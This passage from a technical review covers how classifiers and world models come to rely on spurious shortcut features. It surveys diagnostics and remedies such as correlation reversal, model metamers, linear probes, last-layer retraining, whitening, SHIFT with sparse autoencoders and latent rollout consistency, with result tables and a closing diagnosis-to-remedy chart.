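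The ranking was similar in larger models. On a sample of 100 pairs, the rank correlation with four other models of up to 32 billion parameters was 0.98–0.99 for probes and 0.82–0.92 for fine-tuning. With fine-tuning, every safety-related feature was stronger in Qwen3.6-27B than in the small model. Harmfulness increased a lot, while the others increased less and mostly stayed near the bottom of the ranking. In Qwen3.6-27B, naming the feature worked even for lying, though again mainly with fine-tuning.

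AI tools ran most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong, but put the chance that their overall account is correct at around 80%. Their biggest concern is the generated passages, which they only spot-checked. They ruled out differences in length, topic and paragraph layout as simple explanations, because these predicted the winner at or barely above chance.

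Some results also limit how far a developer can rely on a table that ranks features by strength. The fine-tuned classifier learned mood when the classes were confident, happy passages and hedged, sad ones, but it learned confidence when the moods were swapped. When two features had nearly equal strength, about 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced a classifier that gave the same answer to almost everything. The ranking also did not carry over straightforwardly when six features were correlated at once, and real data often contain many correlated features. A developer can use the ranking to decide which confusions to test first, but would still need to test their own classifier.

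### Reversing a correlation in a world model

World models can also be tested this way. Resani and Shi used a version of the Push-T task that gives the model the positions of the agent and the block as numbers. They added three nuisance variables that have no effect on the physics. In training, these variables had a correlation of 0.95 with how the agent made contact with the block. In the test, they reversed the correlation.

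They also added noise to the positions, so the nuisances helped to indicate where the contact was, and even an ideal predictor would use them in training. If the positions were exact, the nuisances would add no information about what happens next. When the correlation reversed, an ordinary model's error grew 2.9-fold. The error of a more structured model, which had learned to pass an action's effect from the agent to the block, grew 3.1-fold.

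The structured model's error in forecasting the *difference* between acting and doing nothing grew by only 2%. An influence that shifts both forecasts equally cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Developers should therefore test the output that the planner uses.

Reversing a correlation is a good way to detect reliance on a nuisance variable, but it overstates the harm to expect if the correlation merely disappears. For example, the cow detector that relies only on the background does far worse with reversed backgrounds than with random ones.

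The same kind of input can also be used in training as a remedy. Resani and Shi paired each training example with a twin that had the same physical state and action but different nuisance values, and penalised the structured model for predicting different outcomes for the two. They used one of three training runs to set the size of the penalty. In the other two, the error under reversal fell by 43.9% and 55.2%, while the error under training conditions rose by about 4%. In a simulated pushing task where the model had to learn its representation from images, a similar penalty made the representation of an action's effect less sensitive to the nuisance but made the forecasts less accurate.

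### Model metamers

Unlike every test so far, a search for model metamers does not require someone to name the variable to be changed. *MAME* defines metamers as physically different inputs that a system processes as equivalent. The term comes from perception research, where two different mixtures of light can look exactly the same colour.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generate them by adjusting the input instead of the network. They take a natural image x and record the network's internal numbers f(x) at a chosen stage. Then they start from random noise x′ and use gradient descent to reduce

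‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖,

while the network's weights stay fixed. Properties that affect f have to come to match the original. Nothing constrains the properties that f ignores, so they can stay as random as they were at the start.

For the cow detector that uses only the background, a metamer of a cow on grass might be a patch of green noise without an animal. Anyone who looked at it would notice that the cow was missing, even if nobody had thought to test for shape. Jacobsen and colleagues constructed images on the same principle, but their main method required a network that can run backwards, whereas gradient descent on the input works for almost any neural network.

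Feather and colleagues accepted a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the original image, and if the internal numbers it produced matched the original's far better than those of two random images would match each other. They then asked people to sort the metamers into 16 categories. For ten image networks, people recognised metamers from early stages well, but their accuracy fell towards chance for those from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. The results were similar for two networks that recognise spoken words.

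Texture bias does not explain why the metamers were hard to recognise, because those of networks trained on the repainted ImageNet images were just as hard. Adversarial training teaches a network to answer correctly despite small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. It made the metamers easier to recognise, but those from late stages of the network remained harder to recognise than natural images.

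Metamers are direct evidence that a network's representation does not determine some property of the input. They don't show that the property matters in practice, because a camera would almost never produce such images. A network could classify every real photograph correctly and still have metamers that look like noise. The search also doesn't identify the missing variable, and an image of pure noise gives a person few clues. Starting the search from another photograph instead of noise may make the result easier to interpret, since the network can ignore whatever remains of that photograph.

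Feather and colleagues found that how well people recognised a network's metamers closely tracked how well other networks recognised them. If people and other networks all fail to recognise a metamer, the network that produced it probably ignores something that the task did not require it to ignore. A developer can therefore screen metamers automatically and show people only those on which the networks disagree.

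## Looking inside the model for the missing variable

A cow detector may rely on the background whenever the animal and the background suggest different labels. If the camera doesn't capture the animal's shape, a better camera is needed. If the network doesn't encode the shape, its training needs to change. If the network encodes the shape but the output layer doesn't use it, refitting that layer may be enough, and this can take only minutes.

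### Probes

A developer can use a linear probe to check whether the representation contains the shape. The developer freezes the network, runs labelled photographs through it and records the representation of each. The probe learns a weight for each number in the representation so that the weighted sum predicts the shape. The developer then tests the probe on new photographs.

In these photographs, shape must not be correlated with background. If the representation contains only the background, a probe fitted to photographs like those in training will still give the correct shape 95% of the time. With equal numbers of all four combinations of animal and background, it will be correct 50% of the time.

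If the probe fails, the developer can train a separate network to predict the shape from the raw photographs. If this network succeeds, the original network lost the shape. If it also fails, the camera probably never recorded the shape, although the new network may be too weak.

Probing can be more reliable than removing the shortcut from the input. Kirichenko and colleagues tried both on the composite images that show a digit above a harder picture. To remove the shortcut, they replaced the digit with a black rectangle. But a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a network that relies on the digit may treat the black rectangle as a 1. A probe avoids this problem. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, probes identified the lower picture almost as accurately as a network trained on lower pictures alone. This was true even for cars and trucks, which probes identified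 poorly when the digit always matched the label.

A linear probe can miss a variable stored in a nonlinear code. If a representation contains two coin flips, for example, a linear probe cannot correctly classify all four combinations as same or different, but a small neural network can. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) show the same effect in CartPole, a simulation in which a moving cart has to swing up a pole. They passed the exact state of the cart and pole through a nonlinear function that loses no information. Nonlinear probes then recovered the state perfectly, but linear probes did so poorly.

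A nonlinear probe with enough capacity could recognise the animal from the raw pixels by itself, so its success doesn't mean that a linear output layer could use the same information.

No probe shows whether the output depends on the variable. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, for example, the representation usually contained the correct answer even when the output was wrong. To find out, the developer has to change the variable in the input or the representation and see whether the output changes.

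### Bits and directions

A probe's log loss also gives a rough measure of how much the representation R contains about a variable V. No probe can have an average loss below H(V|R), so

I(V;R) ≥ H(V) − (the probe's average log loss on new examples).

If half the animals are cows, H(V) is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the representation contains at least 0.8 bits of information about the shape. A loss of 1 bit gives a lower bound of zero, which doesn't rule out that the representation contains information about the shape, because a better probe might have a lower loss.

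The mutual information I(V;R) doesn't depend on how the representation stores the variable. An invertible scrambling like the one in CartPole leaves it unchanged, even if no linear probe can recover the variable afterwards. A linear probe is therefore the better test for a developer who wants to refit a linear output layer.

The developer can also estimate how much ignoring V increases the loss by training one predictor of the label Y on R alone and another on R and V together. The difference between their losses estimates this increase, which is I(Y;V|R). Neither predictor will be ideal, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

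Sometimes a probe fails because the whole representation has collapsed. Effective rank measures roughly how many directions the representation varies in. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance along the i-th principal direction, a common definition is

effective rank = 2^(−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ).

Four directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 4, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 1.2. A world model with an effective rank near 1 has probably lost most of what it observed. If the effective rank is high and only one probe fails, the model lost the variable that probe tests for during training. This happened in Pendharkar's JEPA, which varied in about 40 directions but missed the patch that determined the reward.

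A representation can have a high effective rank and still be missing a variable. Losing one of 40 directions with equal variance lowers the effective rank only to 39, and losing a direction with little variance hardly changes it. A low effective rank isn't always a fault, because a classifier may need only about as many directions as it has classes.

Classifiers can also collapse within each class, so that every cow has the same representation. No probe could then recover the background, the breed or anything else that differs between cows. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) measured the variation within classes relative to the variation between them on four standard datasets. This ratio fell at first and then stayed roughly constant, even when training ran more than three times as long as usual. So collapse seems unlikely to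 explain why ordinary classifiers neglect core features.

### Retraining the last layer

If a linear probe can recover the core feature, a new output layer can use it. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the last layer of each trained network with one fitted to a small set of examples with equal numbers from every group. In one of their datasets, MultiNLI, the task is to classify whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and a model can use words such as "never" as a shortcut for predicting contradiction.

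| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |

Some decline in the averages is expected because they weight each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually works. Group DRO, a method that trains the whole network with group labels, did about as well on the worst groups of the first three datasets and three points better on MultiNLI.

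Refitting the last layer reduced texture bias much less. When Kirichenko and colleagues tried it on an ImageNet network, using the repainted photographs, the share of the network's answers that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training a whole network on those photographs gave 81.4%, so most of the difference depends on earlier layers.

Later work found that the balance of the new data explains most of the benefit of refitting the last layer. Other researchers had reported that refitting helped even when the new data were as unbalanced as the training data. To test this, Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the original training and the retraining. Retraining substantially improved worst-group accuracy only when its data were better balanced than the original data, and reduced it when they were less balanced. Training the whole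 network at a given ratio also gave about the same worst-group accuracy as refitting only the last layer at that ratio. The advantage of refitting the last layer is therefore that it needs few balanced examples and little computation.

Without balanced examples, a new last layer may repeat the old one's mistake. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, trace this to the same preference for small weights that favours large shortcuts in ordinary training. The penalty on squared weights is

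Σ vₖ²/λₖ,

where vₖ is the effect on the output of a typical variation along direction k, and λₖ is the variance in that direction. Using a high-variance direction therefore costs less.

Whitening removes this preference by rotating and rescaling the representation until every direction has a variance of 1. Holstege and colleagues analysed data much like those in Puli and colleagues' linear experiment, with a core feature, a large shortcut and many noise inputs. If the shortcut matches the label 90% of the time and both features have noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, then by their formulas the core feature contributes 0.97 to the output and the shortcut 0.02, however large the shortcut is.

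On Waterbirds, whitening raised the worst-group accuracy of a new last layer by 13.5 percentage points, and the fitting used no group labels. On MultiNLI it made no significant difference. The method assumes that shortcuts have high variance. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words, the shortcut in MultiNLI, may not have high variance and may also be partly useful. Whitening can also magnify noise when there are about as many examples as directions, so they used a corrected estimate of the variances.

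### Units that mix the lesion and the patch

Some representations mix the core and shortcut features too closely for a new last layer to separate them. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) studied photographs of skin lesions. Almost half the benign cases, but none of the malignant ones, showed a coloured patch stuck to the skin. To test the missing combination, they digitally added patches to images of malignant lesions.

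| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after refitting the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The paper reports that accuracy in the worst group rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst before retraining. After retraining, the worst group was benign lesions without a patch, with an accuracy of 77.7%.

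Patches also still affect the answers. After retraining, accuracy in both classes is higher when a patch is present, which a simple rule that patches mean "benign" can't explain. One possible explanation is that the new layer can distinguish the added patches from real ones.

Le and colleagues examined which parts of an image activated individual units of the representation. Some units responded to the patch and others to the lesion, and retraining mostly sorted these correctly. But it also kept units that responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise. These observations come from selected examples, and the activation maps may be inaccurate.

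### Where the shortcut sits

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured how much each part of a network contributes to its reliance on shortcuts. They divided image networks into six blocks and trained the networks on clean data, where the shortcut does not predict the label, and on skewed data, where it almost always matches the label.

To measure how much the early blocks *forget* the core feature, they kept those blocks from the skewed network and trained the rest on clean data. Any extra error that remained had to come from the early blocks. To measure how much the early blocks *encode* the shortcut, they kept those blocks from the clean network, trained the rest on skewed data, and recorded how far the error fell below that of the fully skewed network. They then extended the early part one block at a time. The table shows each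 block's contribution in a ResNet-18 as a share of the total extra error.

| Block | Encoding, Waterbirds | Encoding, CelebA | Forgetting, Waterbirds | Forgetting, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 6.7% | 0.7% | 0.6% | −0.2% |
| Block 1 | 11.7% | −3.2% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Block 2 | 18.9% | 9.2% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Block 3 | 27.2% | 23.0% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Block 4 | 35.4% | 64.5% | 28.6% | 15.9% |
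| Last layer | 0.4% | 6.2% | 67.0% | 80.2% |

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that earlier layers mainly encode the shortcut and later ones mainly forget the core feature. The earlier layers can still be deep in the network, since most of the encoding on CelebA happens just before the last layer. Models encode small watermarks in the corner of an image sooner. In a small vision transformer, the two blocks after the first layer account for about 80% of the watermarks' encoding.

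In these experiments, no single block was responsible for the forgetting. On Waterbirds, the last layer accounted for 67% of it when it followed the other skewed blocks. But keeping only the last layer from the skewed network and training everything before it on clean data removed almost all of the extra error, because the earlier blocks adapted to that layer.

A last layer can't remove anything from the representation it receives, so "forgetting" there means that the core feature is present but unused. On Waterbirds, the ResNet-18's error was 2.1% after clean training and 18.2% after skewed training. Training only the last layer on clean data brought it to about 7.4%, and training the last two blocks on clean data brought it to about 2.9%. Across all the fine-tuned networks and datasets tested with the strongest skew, the last layer accounted for 67–88% of the increase in error. Tsoy and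 Konstantinov trained the parts side by side instead of refitting the last layer afterwards, so ordinary retraining may recover a different share.

The evidence therefore suggests that, in image classifiers that start from ImageNet weights, the missing variable is more often present but unused than absent. Earlier blocks still account for 12–33% of the loss, and a shortcut that predicts the label perfectly and is much simpler than the core feature can keep that feature out of the representation. In world models that learn their own prediction targets, the variable may be absent. Probes failed to find the ball in one JEPA's representation of Pong, so a new output layer would not have helped.

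### Removing components by hand

Last-layer retraining needs examples in which the shortcut fails. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHIFT, a method for cases where no such examples exist but a person can recognise the shortcut inside the model.

Individual numbers in a representation rarely have one clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the representation x as

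x ≈ b + Σ fᵢvᵢ,

where b and the directions vᵢ are fixed and fᵢ ≥ 0 is the strength of component i for the given input. There are many more components than numbers in x, but training makes most of the strengths zero for any one input. A person can often interpret a component by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

SHIFT then identifies the components that affect the classifier's output. One could set each component's activation f to zero and measure the change in the loss, but this is slow for thousands of components. Marks and colleagues instead estimate the change as −f × (slope of the loss with respect to f), and improve the estimate by averaging the slope at ten points between f and zero. The influential components and the links between them form a feature circuit. A person inspects each component in the circuit, and SHIFT zeroes out those that seem irrelevant to the task.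 An optional last step refits the output layer to the original training data.

SHIFT was tested on classifying short biographies as those of professors or nurses. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. In one language model's circuit, 55 of the 67 components were judged irrelevant to the task, and in another's, 43 of 46 were. The table shows accuracy on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

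| Classifier | Pythia-70M, all groups | Pythia-70M, worst group | Gemma-2-2B, all groups | Gemma-2-2B, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Random components removed | 61.8% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 18.0% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT, output layer refitted | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

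Refitting worked even though gender still predicted every label in the data. With the gender components set to zero, the output layer could use only the remaining information about profession. Removing individual neurons worked much worse. Even when Marks and colleagues used balanced labels to choose the neurons, worst-group accuracy was 41.5% for Pythia and 5.6% for Gemma, because the neurons that encoded gender also encoded profession.

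SHIFT can't restore a variable that the representation lacks. It also doesn't change the part of the representation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce, and that part may contain some of the shortcut. The main experiment uses small models and a shortcut that anyone would recognise as irrelevant. A person who didn't know that a metal token on an X-ray identifies the hospital might leave in the component that represents the token.

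A few labels can replace the person's judgement if the developer already knows the shortcut. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues calculated how strongly each component's activity correlates with the shortcut, then set the top 1% to zero without changing the classifier. With 25 labelled images per group, this raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on skin lesions from 33.5% to 74.9%. Refitting the last layer to the same images instead lowered it to 20.6%, and refitting needed 200 images per group to reach 73.0%.

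The result depends on the network. With AlexNet, an older design, Ahsan and colleagues reached 41.2% on Waterbirds using 25 images per group, compared with 58.4% for last-layer retraining. This is probably because AlexNet's components separate the bird from the background less cleanly.

### When a world model encodes the state but forecasts it wrongly

A world model can represent every variable that matters and still make wrong forecasts. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed this in CartPole by planning with the true simulator and adding noise to its forecasts. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, because the encoder hadn't changed, but the reward fell.

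They call a latent world model, which forecasts representations instead of pixels, faithful if it meets two conditions. Different states must have different representations, and for every state s and action a,

f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)).

Here r(s) is the representation of s, f is the true change of state and f̂ is the learned forecast. Forecasting from the representation must give the same result as letting the state change and then encoding the new state.

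Latent rollout consistency (LRC) tests the second condition. The model encodes the start of a recording and then forecasts H steps ahead using only the recorded actions. LRC is the R² between the model's final forecast and the representation of what actually happened, so a faithful model scores 100% at every H. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three models on three simple simulated tasks, using 1,000 recordings of random actions per task. The table shows some of the CartPole results. In the rows marked "image", the model received one video frame at a time and the true velocities at the start.

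| Model and input | LRC after 10 steps | LRC after 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, exact state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, image | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWorldModel, exact state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWorldModel, image | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

When given images, TD-MPC2 earned almost its full reward even though its forecasts after 30 steps bore little relation to what happened. High reward therefore doesn't show that a model has learned the dynamics accurately. TD-MPC2 also learns directly from reward which actions are good, which may compensate for bad forecasts. That wouldn't help a developer who reused the forecasts for a different task.

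LeWorldModel plans using only its forecasts. Its image version forecast 30 steps well but got little reward, probably because swinging up the pole takes longer. When given the exact state, LeWorldModel forecast accurately and solved the task.

Missing velocities explain part of the gap between images and exact states. TD-MPC2's LRC after 10 steps was 29.6% when it saw three frames at a time and 80.8% when the experimenters supplied the velocities. Supplying velocities didn't help DreamerV3. Complete information isn't always enough, either. LeWorldModel solved CartPole when one invertible layer scrambled the exact state, but failed with two or three layers.

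LRC can't replace probes, because it compares a model only with its own representations. A model that encoded only a fixed background would forecast that background perfectly. Faithfulness also requires the representation to keep the whole state, which most tasks don't need. For a single task, the developer can probe for the variables that matter and measure LRC over the period the planner uses.

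### From finding to remedy

The table assumes that the variable bears on the target and that the developer has fitted the probes to balanced data.

| Finding | Diagnosis | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Even a new network trained on the raw input can't recover the variable | Probably unobserved | Measure the variable, or something that carries information about it |
| The raw input contains the variable, linear and nonlinear probes both fail, and effective rank is high | Unencoded | Change the training objective or data so that the variable lowers the loss, for example with reward labels, and retrain the encoder |
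| Probes for most variables fail and effective rank is very low | General collapse | Strengthen the penalty against collapse and retrain, then probe again |
| A nonlinear probe succeeds and a linear one fails | Encoded in a nonlinear code | Fit a nonlinear output network, or retrain the last few blocks |
| A linear probe succeeds, but the output hardly changes with the variable | Unused | Refit the last layer to balanced examples, or try whitening if there are none |
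| A linear probe succeeds, and the shortcut matches the label in every available example | Unused, with no data to correct it | Remove the shortcut's components with SHIFT, then refit the last layer |
| Accuracy improves after refitting, but the shortcut still changes the output | Core and shortcut features mixed in the same units | Separate them with a sparse autoencoder, or retrain earlier blocks on balanced data |
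| Probes succeed and LRC is low | State encoded, dynamics wrong or encoder too noisy | Retrain the forecasting part and the encoder together, and test over the planner's full horizon |
| LRC is high and the probe for the variable fails | Consistent forecasts of an incomplete representation | Treat the variable as unencoded, whatever the forecast error |
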